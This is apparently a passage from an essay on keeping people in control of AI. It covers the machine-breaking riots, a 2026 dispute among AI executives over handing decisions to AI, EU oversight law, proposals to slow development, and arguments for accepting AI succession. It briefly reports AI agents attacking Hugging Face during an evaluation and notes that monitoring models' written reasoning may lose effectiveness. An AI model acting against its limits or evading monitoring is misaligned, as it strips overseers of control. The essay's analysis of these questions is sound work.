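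Frame-breaking in Nottinghamshire died down early in 1812, at about the time the stocking-makers began to petition Parliament for a law to protect their trade. It returned in 1814, after Parliament had rejected the bill. The timing fits the idea that hope of peaceful control prevents violence, but the historian E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), also points to the thousands of soldiers in the county, the new death penalty and the employers who had agreed to pay better rates, any of which could have stopped the attacks.

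Economists have better evidence on a later outbreak. In 1830, farm labourers across southern and eastern England began to burn hayricks, demand higher wages and destroy threshing machines, which separate grain from straw. Threshing by hand had been their main winter work. They sent letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth studied roughly 3,000 of these incidents in *Rage against the Machines* (2020). No census of threshing machines exists, so they searched newspapers from 66 towns for advertisements that mentioned the machines, such as notices of farm sales. Riots broke out in about 26% of parishes with such an advertisement, compared with about 14% of parishes without one.

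Like the invented figures for data centres, that difference alone could mislead, because farmers might have bought machines where labourers were already troublesome. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by how well their soil suited wheat. Threshing machines worked best on wheat, so farmers on land suited to wheat bought more of them, and unrest does not affect the soil. Parishes with better wheat soil did have more riots, which suggests that the machines helped to cause them. This inference is sound only if wheat soil did not lead to riots in some other way, and some doubt remains because wheat districts also had long periods of winter unemployment.

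Threshing machines had less effect on unrest near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work. A realistic threat to their livelihoods explains that better than wounded pride does. The pattern also suggests a remedy that step 5 leaves out, which is making other work available. Labourers near towns had no more control over the machines than labourers elsewhere, but losing work to a machine did them less harm.

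Most parishes with machines had no riot, and the rioters killed nobody. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé counted 387 wrecked threshing machines in *Captain Swing* (1969). The courts hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Hobsbawm and Rudé still judged the labourers fairly successful against the machines, because many farmers were slow to bring them back. Hobsbawm had earlier called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". The labourers had little political control, but rioting gave them some actual control over their work. A threshing machine stood in one barn and served one district, whereas a company can run copies of the same AI model in data centres on several continents.

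## Proposals for keeping people in control

In November 2026, leading figures at several AI companies publicly argued about whether people should hand important decisions over to AI. None defended giving AI control of society as a whole. They disagreed about who privately favoured it and who was doing anything to prevent it.

### The handover dispute

Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's strategic futures team, had raised the subject in a lecture at Harvard in October. In the published text, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, he imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and manufacture goods. If human managers only slow this company down, they have a strong incentive to stop managing it. If the same thing happens throughout the economy, competition pushes people out of control of commerce without anyone deciding that it should. Ball opposes what he calls the "silent consensus",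 the expectation, common in the industry but rarely stated aloud, that human primacy will end in some way like this.

In November, Altman said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for "all agency and control and voice in the future" would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. At a *New York Times* conference the same month, he rejected even a gradual handover. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he said companies would have to guard against both accidental and intentional transfers of control, and allow for competitive pressure.

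On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, joined in after an Anthropic employee claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, with the help of the company's model Claude. Giella (2026) pointed out in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that nobody had yet checked the proof. Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he added. In a second post, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he said other leaders had already made many of the same points. His own point was that "this path is not inevitable".

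Three days later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that these executives were reacting to a view common inside Anthropic. According to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, some employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, as long as it can do so safely. Mills described Amodei and others as similarly thinking that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than people can, it becomes irrational or even unethical not to hand over control. Proponents compared this to self-driving cars, which people would have good reason to prefer once statistics showed they were safer than human drivers.

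Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei, who had told *The New York Times* in February that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives or safety depended. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

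Amodei replied the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He argued that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and that this argument applied "word for word" to government by AI. The blogger thezvi, who is critical of every company's plans, found the post consistent with Amodei's other public statements (*Being Against Handoverism*). Axios stood by its report (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

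These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Mills presented Amodei as willing to see people step back in particular fields, such as safety, defence and research, but his denial was about government. She also cited a remark closer to government, from a 2024 essay in which he described a possible future economy where AI systems would distribute resources. In his post, he explained the context of an earlier remark about autonomous weapons but did not mention the one about handing over life-critical decisions.

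Amodei then accused some rival chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He wrote that they repeat slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products. According to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with him against the slogans.

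There is some evidence for the charge. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set itself the goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. In June 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote instead in *Built for broad benefit* that AI systems might by that date do a significant fraction of the company's research "in tandem with our own researchers". They added that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. But the first of the post's three goals was still to build an automated AI researcher. The post also called for an international body that could slow AI development. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, that demand fits awkwardly with the company's ambitious goals.

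The charge applies to Anthropic too, since Amodei wrote that the companies' products do not differ much in this respect. In the filing for its first public sale of shares that month, Anthropic said that each version of Claude speeds up work on the next and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Amodei's best counterexample is that Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons, even when it faced legal sanctions. Unlike a statement in favour of human agency, that refusal put the company at risk.

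A statement of this kind gives people perceived control at most. To compare actual control, a buyer would have to find out whether each company's agents ask before taking an irreversible step, how long they run unattended, and whether the customer can stop them.

Outsiders could check one proposal made in the dispute. Wang said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on all laboratories to use the "vast majority" of their computing power for serving people and customers instead of for recursive self-improvement, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. This would give people some actual control over the pace of development, but limiting self-improvement to a share of computing power is a weak limit for a growing company. A company that has a million chips and uses 90% of them for customers has 100,000 left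 for self-improvement. If it grows to ten million chips and keeps the same share, it has a million.

### Automating tasks and governing people

Amodei distinguishes government by AI, which he opposes, from AI completing particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He called his view on such tasks "mixed". He expected large benefits, including many lives saved, but he also listed reasons for restraint. AI systems that build their successors too autonomously could improve too fast for people to control them or adjust. Some uses might have to slow down or stop to give workers time to adapt. People may not be able to trust AI systems' work on AI safety, and they may prefer to do some things themselves.

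The distinction is clear in extreme cases. Someone who lets a car drive her to work has not given up her vote. It is less clear for Ball's imaginary company, which automates research, then contracts, then manufacturing, without ever deciding to let AI govern anything. Amodei has mixed views on automating tasks of this kind. Government could also automate one task at a time. If an AI system summarises the evidence for a minister, drafts the bill and later decides individual cases under it, the minister still signs the law, but it may be hard to identify a decision she made herself.

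Amodei wrote that no single decision-maker should settle how far to automate. Society, governments, companies and individual consumers would each decide part of it. This would spread power, but it is also how people would gradually hand control to AI without deciding to, because nobody would be responsible for adding up the individual decisions. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, has proposed a partial remedy. According to thezvi, it wants governments to require reports on how much of their AI development work companies have automated. Governments could use these reports to work out the total, though the reports would not limit automation.

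Jan Leike, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, has also rejected the silent consensus. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, thinks people should keep control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Well-behaved systems would have to stay far enough ahead of badly behaved ones to contain them, and Barak thinks that on the present path people will fail at this and lose control. He would therefore need a limit on the rate of progress, and thezvi objects that he doesn't know how to set or enforce one. Thezvi thinks the companies know that a handover is unpopular but have no workable alternative, and that every plan for avoiding one is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

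### Legal duties of human oversight

The European Union has the most detailed general law on human oversight of AI. Article 14 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many of those used in hiring, lending, policing and border control. The companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do the overseeing must be able to:

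- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

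If an organisation follows all this, its reviewers have actual control over individual decisions, but the job applicant or borrower does not. She gets a reviewer who works for the organisation judging her and, under a separate article, a right to an explanation of some decisions. Whether she feels in control probably depends on whether she can reach that reviewer and change the result.

The failures of oversight described earlier also weaken these duties. Telling reviewers about automation bias does not cure it. The law goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer alone wrongly approved 40% of false matches, two who judged independently would both approve only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). But if the second reviewer always agreed with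 the first, the figure would stay at 40%, despite double the staff costs. The benefit depends on keeping the first reviewer's decision from the second.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported that in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Supporters of a delay argued that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. But until the duties apply, the law may give people more perceived control than actual control, because Europeans who have heard that it guarantees human oversight may think it already protects them.

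Article 14 would do little about superintelligence even if it applied today. It regulates uses of AI, and the Act generally exempts research and testing that companies do before releasing a system. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, which is the kind of activity this exemption covers. The Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models mainly require developers to assess and reduce risks and to report serious incidents, and they don't give anyone outside the company a stop button.

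### Slowing development

Proposals to slow development are meant to give people time to develop ways to control AI before they need them. Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The same week, Ball called for an end to the race and asked why he should envy another country for more quickly building machines that it could not control either, according to Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026).

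In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies bring in independent evaluators, coordinate with one another on the pace of progress, and eventually cooperate worldwide. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first of these steps on its own and that Altman promised to match it. Employees of AI companies also supported slower development in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*.

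The three steps give people different amounts of control. Evaluators who work inside a company could learn of an incident within days, while the public learned of some of the 2026 incidents only months later. People need this information to exercise control, but it does not stop a training run. If an evaluator finds a serious problem and the company disagrees, somebody else must have the power to halt the work. The evaluators may also find less over time. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, one of the main ways to monitor it, may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

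Coordination between AI companies would give people actual control over the pace of development, as long as the companies kept to it. Each company would gain by going faster while the others held back, and Altman and Pachocki acknowledge that such incentives are hard to escape. Competitors who agree to slow down together could also break competition law unless governments permit it. Altman and Pachocki propose an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI projects and slow them when necessary.

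In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Gordon Goldstein, who writes on technology and security, describes what Anthropic wants as arms control for AI, which he thinks may be imperative but difficult to achieve. The political obstacles are large. Exame reported that President Trump had dismissed concern about existential risk and said his priority was to stay ahead of China. Arms control treaties also depend on inspection. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily tell from outside a data centre whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model.

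Others want a longer delay. A plan by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If a parliament needed two years to pass a law on AI, three to see how it works and two more to correct it, a ten-year dangerous stage would leave three years with the corrected law in force, while a one-year stage would end a year before the first version passed.

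The strictest proposal is a ban on developing superintelligence. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in", a condition that would give the public something close to a veto.

An enforced limit on development comes closer than any other proposal to giving people actual control. It also eases the commitment problem by slowing the shift in power. But people would have to impose it while they still can, and a limit that only some countries observe may just change who builds the system first. Its effect on perceived control is hard to predict, because seeing governments enforce a limit would reassure some people but might convince others that the danger is worse than they had thought.

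### Elections, citizens' assemblies and local consent

Every side in the handover dispute appealed to the public. Amodei wants "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI, and Altman and Pachocki want people, institutions and societies to shape the future along with the companies. None of them has said in much detail how voters would do this.

Elections are the obvious way to keep people in control. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate in 2028, said in November that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". If candidates compete on the issue, voters can choose between policies, and the winners can pass laws that companies must obey. Voters as a group then have some actual control over companies, but each voter has only one vote among millions, and that vote must also reflect their views on taxes, health care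 and other issues.

In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) doubts that elections are enough to keep people in control. He argues, much as Kulveit and colleagues do, that rulers who no longer need people as soldiers, officials or taxpayers may stop bargaining with them. People could then be on their way to losing power "even if the routine of voting for our representatives is maintained". In that case, voting would still make people feel in control even though it no longer gave them much actual control.

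A citizens' assembly gives fewer people a more informed say. The organisers choose members by lottery so that the group roughly resembles the population. The members hear experts, deliberate over several weekends and make recommendations. Ireland convened 99 citizens this way in 2016. They recommended relaxing the country's ban on abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum two years later.

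The Irish recommendation had a path to a binding vote, which many assemblies lack. In 2019, France asked 150 citizens for ways to cut carbon emissions, and President Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". His government then weakened or dropped many of them. When the members met again in early 2021 to grade the government's treatment of their work, they gave it an average score of 3.3 out of 10. We would expect this reaction from Folger's frustration effect.

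AI companies have tried something similar. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the results. The participants influenced that model, but Anthropic chose the question, decided how to turn the answers into training and was free to ignore them. It also didn't ask them whether it should build more powerful systems.

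On a smaller scale, local consent could give a town the right to refuse a data centre, or to approve it on conditions such as a limit on water use. Many towns might use this right, since Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. It would give residents both perceived and actual control over land, water and noise. But as the earlier discussion of blocked projects showed, it would give them very little control over AI itself, unless so many places refused that companies ran short of sites. In that case, people in the towns that most need the tax revenue would probably decide for everyone.

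### Accepting a successor

Some people do not think humans should try to stay in charge. The journalist Ezra Klein suggests a test of one's own view in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a Bulgarian reprint of his *New York Times* essay. He imagines a button that would make China so dominant that Americans could barely follow developments at the frontier of science, economics or world politics. In return, Americans would get new medicines, cheap energy and more wealth than ever, but they could never undo the decision. Klein thinks many AI developers' hopeful vision is a more extreme version of this bargain, with AI in China's place.

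People who would press the button accept being superseded because they think humans would be better off. The argument Mills reported, about curing diseases and preventing disasters, is roughly of this kind. A second group accepts being superseded for the sake of the successor.

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by reward), is the best-known member of the second group. In talks and interviews since 2023, he has argued that humanity has no single government or shared view of how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over time. He concludes that succession by AI, or by AI-enhanced people, is inevitable, and that people should prepare for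 it instead of resisting. He suggests that they could regard AI systems as a kind of offspring and take pride in them.

The first and last steps are the weakest. Countries have limited the spread of nuclear weapons without agreeing on how to run the world, so disagreement does not rule out restraint. The last step relies on the rule that more intelligent beings dominate less intelligent ones, which AI Impacts found suggestive but invalid. Even if all four steps were right, it would not follow that people should welcome succession, since people can reasonably try to delay something inevitable, as most do with death.

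Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur and writer, would accept AI superseding humanity only if it were a "worthy successor", which he defines as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He thinks it would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and values. Because he does not think present systems are worthy, he favours international governance and opposes a race to build them. He therefore supports some of the same measures as people who want to keep humans in charge permanently, though he sees human control as temporary.

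Both versions face the objection that they count the value of the successor but leave out the people it replaces. Parents usually choose to have children, and children seldom take away their parents' say while the parents are alive. Most people alive today have not chosen to create a successor. A few thousand employees of AI companies would in effect be choosing for about eight billion others, many of whom have children and plans of their own. Sutton has replied to such worries that it is presumptuous for people to insist that the future turn out as they want. But somebody's wishes will shape the future anyway, and his view would give more weight to the builders' wishes.

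Faggella's test is also hard to apply because scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious. A system that imitated human writing could describe a rich inner life without having one, so people might hand the world over to a successor that could not enjoy it.

Acceptance gives people neither control nor the feeling of it. It could still prevent a war between people and AI systems, since people who welcome a successor have no reason to attack it, but everybody else would have to share the feeling. De Garis expected the war to result from the division between those who would build a successor and those who would not. Mills reports a milder form of this worry among AI executives, some of whom are privately annoyed by talk of handing decisions to AI because they fear it feeds the public backlash.

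### When reassurance weakens the demand for safeguards

A measure that makes people feel safer can make them less willing to support a stronger one. This has not been tested for AI, but David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found it in climate policy. In the six experiments they report in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), people were less likely to support a carbon tax if they could also choose a "nudge" that enrolled households in renewable energy by default, although the nudge would do far less. The researchers think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. Support for the tax recovered when they told people how small the nudge's effect was.

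A similar effect could make a weak safeguard on AI worse than none. Suppose a strong law would cut the risk of losing control by half and has a 40% chance of passing. The expected reduction in risk is 20%. Suppose companies then adopt a voluntary pledge that cuts the risk by 5% until a strong law replaces it. If the pledge reassures legislators enough to lower the law's chance of passing to 30%, the expected reduction falls to 18.5% (0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5%). If the chance fell only to 35%, the pledge would do more good than harm.

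One possible case is the voluntary accord on superintelligence that six technology companies signed at the White House in September. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. Wang listed Meta's part in it as one reason he was proud of the company's safety record. Nobody has measured whether the accord made legislators or the public less interested in a binding law. It might even help such a law pass, because companies that already pay for auditors have less to lose from a law that makes their rivals pay too.

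The climate experiments suggest publishing a safeguard's limits along with the safeguard. A company could say, for example, that its evaluators have seen every model but cannot delay a release. This would reassure people less than a slogan about human control, but it would give them a more accurate idea of the control they still lack.

### When fear concentrates power

Altman argued in an interview in August that people who worry about AI escaping human control may help bring about another danger, in which a few companies or individuals control it. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) quotes him describing their thinking: "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety." If only a few organisations seem trustworthy enough to handle a dangerous technology, it becomes natural to exclude everyone else, which gives those few power over the rest.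 Those people might feel safer, and humanity would in a sense still control AI, but most people would have no part in that control.

SiliconANGLE took the remark as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei, who favours more regulation. Altman has an interest in this argument because regulation would restrict his company, and he offered no evidence that fear has had the effect he describes. His own proposals also have this problem, since the international body he and Pachocki want, which could slow development everywhere, would be one of the most powerful organisations in history.

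Ball's lecture met the same objection. *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, a critical account in the student magazine The Harvard Salient, reports that he suggested confining some information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. It argues that this would leave AI to a government-backed monopoly, presumably including his employer. In his August essay, however, Ball wants any collective action to be as narrow as possible and says that no company or small group of companies should control the economy. But he also warns that if anyone can use the most powerful systems, one malicious person could easily harm millions.

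In 1946, fear of nuclear weapons led the United States to propose giving an international authority extraordinary power. Under the Baruch Plan, the authority would own or manage every potentially dangerous nuclear activity in the world, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused because it did not trust the United States to do so and saw the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly.

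One way to limit the danger is to separate the power to stop AI systems from the power to use them. Just as a food inspector can close a restaurant but not run it, an AI inspectorate could have the authority to halt a training run but no access to the finished model, and courts could review its decisions. This would give the public more actual control than entrusting the most capable systems to one company or ministry, and it would require less trust in anyone's intentions. It would not work if governments exempted their own armed forces, because those governments could then shut down everyone else's systems and keep their own.
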